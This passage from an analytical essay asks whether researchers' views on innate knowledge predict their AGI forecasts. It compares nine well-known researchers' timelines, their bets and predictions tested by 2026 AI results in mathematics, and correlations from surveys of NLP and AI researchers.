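The public forecasts of well-known researchers fit poorly with the idea that a person's theory of the mind largely decides their timeline, which would lead nativists to expect AGI late and empiricists to expect it early. Some of the strongest believers in learning think AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and several people have changed their forecasts by decades without changing their view of what is innate.

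The table covers nine people. Marcus calls himself a "card carrying nativist" and counts Pinker as another. Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work. Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each person means something slightly different by AGI, and Pinker and Gopnik give no date because they reject the concept.

| Person | View of what is innate | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
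|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | A rich mixture of innate mechanisms | No AGI by 2029 (2022) | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 (December 2025) |
| Pinker | Specialised innate mechanisms | "Better and better gadgets" (2022) | Machines will "probably always" beat people at some things and not others (2023) |
| Chollet | Core knowledge, plus general learning | About 10 years | About 5 years (2025) |
| Karpathy | Evolution supplies much of what animals can do | None | About 10 years (October 2025) |
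| LeCun | Basic drives and little else | At least 10 years, probably much more (March 2024) | Several years, perhaps 10 (October 2024) |
| Sutton | General learning methods | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 (2015) | No date, but language models are the wrong basis (September 2025) |
| Hinton | People learn language | 30 to 50 years or more (before 2023) | 5 to 20 years (May 2023, repeated in August 2025) |
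| Gopnik | Simple starting theories that children revise | None | No date; language models are "cultural and social technologies" (2025) |
| Patel | Good settings for learning, but little knowledge | 60% by 2040 (2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |

### What Marcus and Pinker have committed to

Marcus's forecasts are about when AGI won't arrive. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029. In December 2024 he made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

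If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Let *p* be the chance that AI can do eight of the tasks. The bet is even when

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000

which makes *p* about 91%. Brundage should accept these odds only if he is more than 91% confident, but Marcus should accept them at any lower figure. The bet therefore gives almost no information about Marcus's own timeline, and the two men added a note warning readers not to infer it from the odds.

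A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. That forecast leaves room for AGI in 2028 or 2029, but in 2022 he had bet against AGI in those years too, and that bet conflicts with Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Neither of Marcus's predictions includes a date by which he expects AGI.

Pinker, by contrast, objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. In June 2022 he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He also separated the question of how people think from the question of how to build useful machines, pointing out that an aeroplane can outdo a bird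 while working differently, so he did not infer from nativism that machines would fail.

Aaronson argued that a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed, and that anyone would call the result superintelligent. Pinker answered that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up barely helps unless the thinker is already good at choosing which theories to consider. He added that faster thinking would not make experiments run faster. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would be as good at choosing theories as the real one.

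In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT replace human writers* (2023), Pinker called AGI "incoherent". A longer extract in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) includes his reason, that real intelligence is a set of algorithms for particular kinds of problems. This resembles the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised programs, so nativism may well have shaped his view. But his view doesn't imply a date for AGI, and a large enough set of such algorithms could still add up to AGI.

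Some people who are not committed to nativism share his suspicion of the concept. Cerf (2026) reports in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that Michael Jordan, whose early network Elman adapted, told the newspaper Libération in October 2026 that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term".

### Empiricists who doubt language models

The empiricist argument for early AGI depends on the premise that current methods already supply the right learning mechanisms. LeCun, Sutton and Gopnik all consider learning central to intelligence, but each rejects that premise for a different reason.

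LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a machine that would learn from video and other sensory input to predict what happens next, then use its predictions to plan. Its main innate component would be a fixed module that scores how good or bad the machine's situation is, much as pain and hunger do. In 2023 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds models of the world.

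Yann LeCun is more sceptical of language models than of short timelines. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By October he was writing that it would take several years, if not a decade. He disagreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the method, but noted that their estimates agreed. Altman had spoken of a few thousand days (3,000 days is about eight years).

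Sutton objects to how language models get their knowledge. He ended his 2019 essay, which forecasters often quote in favour of scaling, by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model imitates what people write and has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether an action worked. He wants agents that keep learning from the results of their own actions. Yet in a 2015 talk he had put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Someone can think companies are scaling the wrong thing and still expect AGI within a few decades.

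Gopnik compares machines with children, who explore and run small experiments. With Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, she argued in the journal Science in 2025 that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways of organising and passing on what people already know. In an earlier study, she and two colleagues asked children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People usually chose the teapot, which has a round base, but models more often chose the ruler, which is associated with compasses in text. But Gopnik isn't a straightforward empiricist. She and Andrew Meltzoff called their own theory "starting-state nativism" because they thought babies are born with theories that they later revise or replace.

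An empiricist can consistently expect AGI to be far off, because someone can believe that minds come from general learning without knowing which algorithm does the learning, what experience it needs or how long people will take to discover that algorithm. The same is true of Byrnes, who thinks that most of the brain learns from scratch.

Hinton is the clearest example of a researcher whose view of learning changed his AGI forecast. Until 2023 he thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, partly because he assumed that the brain had a better learning method than backpropagation. Then he noticed that language models store far more facts than any person knows, in about a hundredth as many connections. Copies of a model can also share what they learn, which brains can't do. He concluded that backpropagation might be the better method and cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, without changing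 his view of how much people are born with.

### A test of innate priors and a newborn zebra

Chollet based his ARC puzzles on core knowledge, but in the 2019 paper that introduced them he rejected both the blank slate and the theory that the mind is a bundle of special-purpose programs. He expected progress to come from systems that adapt to a new problem while working on it, and doubted that larger models trained in the old way would be enough. When reasoning models began to adapt in this way, he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. His views about core knowledge in infants gave him no reason to keep the longer estimate once machines could adapt.

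On Patel's podcast in October 2025, Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away. In the same conversation, he pointed out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which trial and error can't explain, so evolution must have supplied the skill. He used this nativist example to explain why engineers shouldn't try to copy animals, not to justify a longer timeline. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain a network on text instead, which he called "crappy evolution".

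He gave different reasons for his estimate of a decade. Models did not retain what people taught them, could not use computers reliably and were not good enough at handling images and other inputs. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and the estimate was his intuition after about 15 years in the field. If pretraining is a rough substitute for evolution, the zebra example is arguably a reason for optimism, because machines can acquire their own version of what animals inherit.

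### Predictions that events have tested

LeCun made one of the clearest predictions about what AI can't learn from text. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text alone. By 2023 OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly, so the prediction failed, although their answers don't show that a machine could move a table without breaking anything.

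In 2023 LeCun offered a mathematical argument. Suppose each token a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, but one of 10,000 tokens has only about a 0.005% chance. Long chains of reasoning should therefore be nearly impossible.

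The formula is right if nobody can undo an error. But suppose a checker examines each step and the model tries again whenever a step fails. If half of its attempts succeed, a proof of 10,000 steps takes about 20,000 attempts, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Without a checker, the chance of getting every step right would be 0.5 to the power of 10,000. In practice the model also has to abandon valid steps that don't lead to a proof, so it needs more attempts than this. Still, checking helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, where computer programs can check proofs exactly.

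Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected from GPT-3. He argued that the model could not represent intentions, and that this was why nobody used it to answer email or write articles or legal briefs. ChatGPT came out five months later and people soon used it for all three, though some lawyers have submitted briefs that cite invented cases. Pinker admitted in the same essay that his intuitions about what networks could do had already proved wrong.

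Aaronson had proposed a test in that debate, writing that everyone would know much more by the end of the decade because it would be clear whether larger models could do things like "generate original mathematical proofs". The answer came early, in 2026. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) reports that AI began to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics in about the middle of May. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

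In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated predictions about AI in a social media thread, which led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026.

Marcus was impressed but did not change his position. After OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had not explained its procedure or its failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell. He called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but gave several reasons why it was not AGI:

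- Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided Anthropic's Claude for months.
- The proof runs to 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus knew, introduces no new technique.
- It relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years.
- Few other fields have anything like Lean, so success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine, business or robotics.

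The last point is the strongest, and the arithmetic of checked steps supports it. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so he didn't invent this objection after the fact. Sutton made a similar distinction in 2025, telling Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

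The point about human guidance is weaker. According to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, which leaves much less room for a human guide. Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is also poor, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays.

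Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticises people who keep changing the test. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when machines solved Millennium problems. He thinks they should now admit that this has happened. It is fair to ask that of anyone who once named such a test, but it doesn't apply equally to every sceptic. Marcus and Brundage asked for paradigm-shifting discoveries, and Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's solution.

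The proofs also don't test the nativists' claims about objects and people, because nobody thinks evolution prepared the mind for problems like the Riemann hypothesis. They do show that a trained network can do more than repeat what people have already written. That counts against Gopnik's comparison with print, because a printing press can't solve an open problem, though Gopnik could still reply that the models found new combinations of existing ideas.

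Optimists have a poor record too. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus still cited this as an infamous miss in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public forecasts, had settled five by September. Four were wrong because they overestimated how quickly AI would progress, and the fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was correct. Because the site follows "the loudest public predictions", this 20% success rate probably understates how well careful forecasters do.

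### Why Patel changed his mind

On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thought AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

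Patel first changed his view because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school contest, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium problem. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. But unlike Ord, he takes this to show that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

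He then argues that this kind of ability matters more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians settle conjectures as a means to understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had identified attention as useful before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A tireless machine that connects existing ideas might find many such methods.

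Evidence from inside the companies pointed the same way:

- METR, an independent evaluator, concluded after three months inside Anthropic that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.
- Anthropic reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.
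- At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of AI users among researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

METR's finding is the strongest of these, because spending and the share of work that AI leads don't measure how much the work achieves. The inference from mathematics to AI research is weaker, because Lean can check a proof exactly, while testing a new training method may take weeks on expensive chips, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

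This evidence isn't about infants, brains or innate knowledge, and Patel hasn't withdrawn his June argument that machines need far more data than people to learn a lasting skill. In his 24 November follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that the learning abilities models lack "do in fact impair their productivity". He still sees the gap but now expects AI to help close it much sooner. A reader of his June essay had called this kind of plan circular because it relies on machines without human-like learning to discover human-like learning. But a system doesn't need to have an ability itself in order to work out how to build it, just as people designed aircraft without being able to fly.

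Patel was one of many people who revised their dates that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought most of the revisions were in the right direction but months late, because METR had largely confirmed what the companies were already saying. He also worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Others kept later dates. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year, which suggests he thinks AI has not yet completed the video-game task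 in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

### Why nine people can't show a correlation

These cases show that certain combinations of views are possible, but not how common each combination is, because the nine people are not a random sample.

News coverage can make the connection between researchers' views of the mind and their timelines look stronger than it is. Suppose a field has 500 nativists and 500 empiricists, and half of each group expects AGI soon, so view of the mind and timeline are unrelated. If journalists are four times as likely to quote nativists with late dates and empiricists with early ones as to quote the others, about eight of every ten people quoted would fit that stereotype. A writer who looks for surprising exceptions makes the opposite mistake, and the connection looks weaker than it is. LeCun, Sutton and Gopnik are in the table partly because they are exceptions.

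Even a random sample of nine would be far too small to show whether two views are related. If they are unrelated in the whole population, the correlation in a sample of nine will usually fall between about −0.66 and +0.66, on a scale from −1 to +1. These nine people also influence each other. Patel interviewed Sutton, Karpathy and Chollet, Pinker relied on examples from Marcus and Davis, and Marcus, in his predictions for 2026, mentioned Sutton's doubts as a sign that opinion was shifting.

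It is also hard to decide what to count. Marcus gives only years by which he thinks AGI won't have arrived, Hinton gives a 15-year range, and Patel is forecasting something more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss timelines, from a new ability in a laboratory to the point when people can no longer change the outcome. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that changing the definition can move a forecast by decades, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

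Labels such as "sceptic" and "optimist" can exaggerate those differences. Marcus and Scott Alexander argued fiercely about scaling in 2022, but when Aaronson looked at the probabilities behind their proposed bets for 2030, he found that they differed much less than the argument suggested. A study that sorted them into opposite camps would overstate their disagreement.

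## What surveys of researchers show

A survey of several hundred researchers can show how often two views go together, which a sample of nine well-known people is too small to do. The most useful survey is the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, whether they agreed with 32 controversial statements, including some about scaling, built-in structure and AGI.

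### Who answered

Michael and colleagues wanted the views of active researchers, meaning people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 met this definition, or about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met it overall. The published results cover only these 327.

The organisers emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), handed out stickers at its conference in Dublin, posted on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, and wrote personally to prolific authors. They promised $10 to charity for each response. The resulting sample was lopsided. 37% of respondents came through Twitter, and 73% worked in universities. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members, and people living in China made up 3%, compared with 9% of members.

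Answers differed by region. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. The overall figure was 51%, which implies about 37% outside the United States. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, the overall figure would have been about 46%. Michael and colleagues chose not to make corrections like this, partly because the few Asian researchers who responded may not be typical of the many who didn't.

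### Scaling, structure and AGI

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or decline to take a side. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The table gives the key wording of four statements ("ML" is machine learning). The percentages combine "agree" and "weakly agree" and leave out people who took no side.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
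| "Scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient" for solving any important NLP problem in practice, given the computing power and data that might become available by 2100 | 17% | 47% |
| "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory", such as syntax, "will be necessary" for some important problems | 50% | 38% |
| "Expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as universal grammar or symbolic systems, "will be necessary" for some important problems | 51% | 37% |
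| "Recent developments in large-scale ML modeling", for example in language models, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |

Researchers overestimated by 30 percentage points the share of their colleagues who believed in scaling. This was the largest gap in the survey, and it suggests that public argument about scaling poorly reflected what the field believed.

Roughly a third or more of respondents must have rejected both scaling and built-in structure, since about 83% rejected the first statement and only 51% accepted the third. Some of them may have expected better general methods, and others better ways of posing problems, which 33% of respondents picked as the likely source of the most influential advances of the next ten years. That was the most popular answer, ahead of both scaling and better algorithms.

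Similarly, at least 40% saw recent progress as a significant step towards AGI without believing that scaling would solve every problem in their own field. The percentages alone are consistent with anywhere from 8% to 51% of respondents believing both in expert-designed biases and in progress towards AGI. Narrowing that range requires knowing how strongly the two answers are correlated.

### What a rank correlation measures

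Michael and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. They ordered people by how much they agreed with one statement, ordered them again for a second statement, and compared each person's two positions. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks and *n* is the number of people. Suppose five people rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one statement and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on the other. Four of the differences are 1 and the last is 0, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give +1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

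The survey offered only a few possible answers, so there were many ties. People who give the same answer share an average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Michael and colleagues placed people who took no side in the middle and found that leaving them out hardly changed the results.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other accounts for, assuming a straight-line relationship. These are some of the published values:

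| Pair of views | ρ | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only models could understand language; recent progress is a step towards AGI | +0.42 | 18% |
| Text-only models could understand language; linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 | 14% |
| Text-only models could understand language; the field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 | 12% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary; the field focuses too much on scale | +0.34 | 12% |
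| Text-only models could understand language; scaling solves any important problem | +0.30 | 9% |

So people who thought that a language model could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI and less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary. It's tempting to conclude that people who wanted linguistic structure were less likely to see progress towards AGI. But two views can both be related to a third without being related to each other in the way one would expect. If their correlations with the third view are *a* and *b*, their own correlation can be anything within

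ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For +0.42 and −0.38, this is −0.16 ± 0.84, or about −1 to +0.68. The first two rows of the table are therefore consistent with either a positive or a negative link.

### A limit on the missing correlations

There is another way to narrow the range. Michael and colleagues listed the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, and the weakest of these was 0.28, ignoring the sign. The list doesn't include the correlation between progress towards AGI and either linguistic structure or expert-designed biases. Neither can therefore be stronger than about 0.28 in either direction, and since

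0.28² ≈ 0.078

each of those views accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in how people ranked on progress towards AGI. The paper shows the remaining correlations only as colours on a grid, without exact values.

The statement about expert-designed biases, which comes closest to nativism, is not in the list of 20. It was therefore at most weakly related to every view in the other parts of the survey, including views on whether language models could understand language.

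But a correlation that explains only 8% of the variance can still mean a sizeable difference between groups. Suppose everyone had answered yes or no, with 51% saying that expert-designed biases are necessary and 57% saying that recent progress is a step towards AGI. At a correlation of −0.28, 43% of the people who thought biases necessary would see recent progress as a step towards AGI, compared with 71% of the rest. Someone's view of biases would still be a poor guide to their view of AGI, but a journalist who interviewed 50 people from each group would probably notice the difference.

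The limit also applies only to the answers these 327 people gave. Even with a random sample of that size, a correlation of 0.28 would be compatible with a true value of up to about 0.38, which would raise the share to 14%. Careless or ambiguous answers also weaken correlations. If people were asked each question twice and their two answers correlated at only 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to about 0.47 between the underlying views. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how consistent these answers are.

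### The "scaling maximalism" component

Michael and colleagues also looked for broader patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of answers on which people differ most, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining differences, and so on. They analyzed 101 features, which included demographic details as well as opinions.

They named the first component "Scaling Maximalism". People who scored high on it tended to think that models could understand language, that the field did not focus too much on scale, that the carbon footprint of large models was not a major concern, and that linguistic structure was unnecessary. It explained 11.7% of the variance, compared with about 1% for an average component, so these opinions did cluster, but the component left most of the disagreement unexplained. It took 34 components to explain 80% of the variance.

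The belief that recent progress is a step towards AGI was not among the five strongest contributors to this component. It was the second strongest contributor to another component, "Concern about Fast Progress", which explained 5.5% of the variance. Respondents' views on whether scaling works were therefore partly separate from their views on whether AGI is getting closer. In the peer-reviewed version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) describe all the correlations as weak to moderate and warn against sorting individuals into camps.

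They also think the answers reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Someone might reject a statement because it sounds like the slogan of a group they dislike. If people choose a side rather than judge each statement separately, their views could look more closely connected than they are.

### Two surveys after ChatGPT

The metasurvey took place six months before ChatGPT came out. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked mainly in universities and 53% were in North America. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

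AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Only slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions about reasoning, so the 61.8% comes to about 160 people, or a third of the sample. Those who answered may have been unusually favourable to symbolic methods, since 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research.

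It's also unclear what counts as half a system. A language model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic tool, but the symbolic share could be anywhere from tiny to nearly total, depending on whether one counts computation, lines of code or steps in the argument. A symbolic technique also doesn't have to be built in, since a network might acquire one through training. Only 23.7% of those who answered said a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so many of those who wanted a large symbolic share probably had something looser in mind.

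*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these researchers, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. They could also tick which animals and machines they considered intelligent, and the share who ticked chatbots based on language models fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

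About 45% of cognitive scientists called current systems intelligent, compared with about 14% of computational linguists. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in opinions about future systems. This is slight evidence against the idea that researchers' training determines what they expect from AI. However, some of the groups were very small, and a researcher's field is a poor guide to their nativism, since cognitive science includes both nativists like Pinker and empiricists like McClelland.

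Højer and colleagues suggest that researchers have become more willing to credit language models with understanding. In their survey, only 36% ticked language understanding as something current systems lack, whereas the 2022 respondents had split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language. The comparison is shaky because the earlier question was about what some future model could do. An unticked box is also weak evidence of what a respondent believes. For example, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body.

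### Nativism about people and a date for AGI

None of these three surveys appears to measure both researchers' nativism and their AGI timelines. The statement about expert-designed biases comes closest to measuring nativism, but it is about engineering. Someone with an empiricist view of how children learn could agree with it because an important application, such as translating a language with few written texts, has too little data, and a nativist could disagree because a machine can use far more language than a child hears.

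The statement's examples also mix different kinds of structure. Universal grammar is specific to language, but a symbolic system can be used for any subject, and a "cognitively-inspired" component could be as general as memory or attention. Buckner, who calls himself a moderate empiricist, could accept the statement if it refers to general components like these. The statement also specifies biases designed by experts, so someone who expects training to produce the necessary biases should disagree with it, however strong those biases are.

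The questions about AGI don't measure when respondents expect it either. A person can think that language models are a significant step towards AGI and still expect the remaining steps to take a century. LeCun rejects language models but expects human-level AI fairly soon.

Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers more directly about innateness in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which put 100 questions to 1,785 of them. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists "Concepts: empiricism or nativism?" among the questions, along with one about the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Comparing answers to the two questions would show whether nativists about concepts are more likely to deny that such a system understands Chinese. It would not show when they expect AGI, and most philosophers don't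 study AI.

The 2009 PhilPapers survey helps show what counts as a strong correlation between opinions. The largest in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* is 0.56, between two closely connected views in ethics. Atheism and the view that the mind is physical correlate at 0.39. These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the metasurvey's 0.42 is fairly high for two separate opinions. A correlation just below 0.28 would be modest but not negligible.

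### A survey that would answer the question

A better survey would have to be large, because even a real connection between nativism and timelines could be weak. Suppose nativism affects a forecast only through a chain of beliefs. Nativists are more likely to think that AGI needs innate structure, people who think so are more likely to doubt that current methods can acquire it, and people who doubt this are more likely to expect AGI late. If each of these three links has a correlation of 0.5 and there are no other connections, the overall correlation is

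0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Nativism would then account for less than 2% of the variation in dates, even though some people did base their dates on their view of nativism. A survey would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and about 1,500 to estimate it to within 0.05.

The organisers should draw names at random from lists of authors in AI, linguistics and developmental psychology, pay people to respond, and follow up with those who don't. Relying on volunteers would attract people with strong opinions. The sample should include psychologists because AI researchers may never have thought much about infants, and someone without a settled view of the mind can't be basing a forecast on one.

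To measure nativism, the survey should ask only about people, with several questions each on grammar, objects, number and other minds. For example, respondents could estimate the probability that a baby with no experience of hidden objects would expect them to still exist. Asking several questions per subject would reduce the effect of careless answers, and scoring each subject separately would show whether nativism about grammar matters more than nativism about objects. The survey should then ask separately about each step in the argument, including how long engineers would need to supply any missing structure.

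Questions about the date of AGI also need careful wording. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the first and by 2116 for the second, although the two questions seem to describe much the same thing. A new survey should therefore define AGI by a list of concrete abilities and ask for the probability that it arrives by several fixed years, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060. It should also accept "never" as an answer, since leaving out people who reject the idea of AGI would exclude some of the most committed nativists.

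Half of the respondents should give their forecast before answering questions about the mind, and the other half afterwards. If forecasts correlate more strongly with views of the mind in the second group, people are probably adjusting their forecasts to match what they have just said. The organisers should also record each person's age, employer and research goals. Højer and colleagues found that the 16% of respondents who aim to build intelligent technology were more likely to call both current and future systems intelligent, and these people might also differ in their views of the mind.

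Even a strong correlation between researchers' theories of the mind and their AGI forecasts would not show which came first. Someone impressed by language models might come to expect AGI soon and become an empiricist as a result. To help test this, survey organisers could run an experiment before asking for forecasts. They could give a random third of respondents a summary of the best evidence that infants and newly hatched chicks have innate knowledge, another third a summary of the best evidence against innate knowledge in people, and the rest an unrelated text. If the summaries change people's views of infants but not their forecasts, those people are not basing their forecasts on a theory of the mind. Surveying the same people every year would provide a second test, because some would change their minds about infants and many more would probably change their forecasts.
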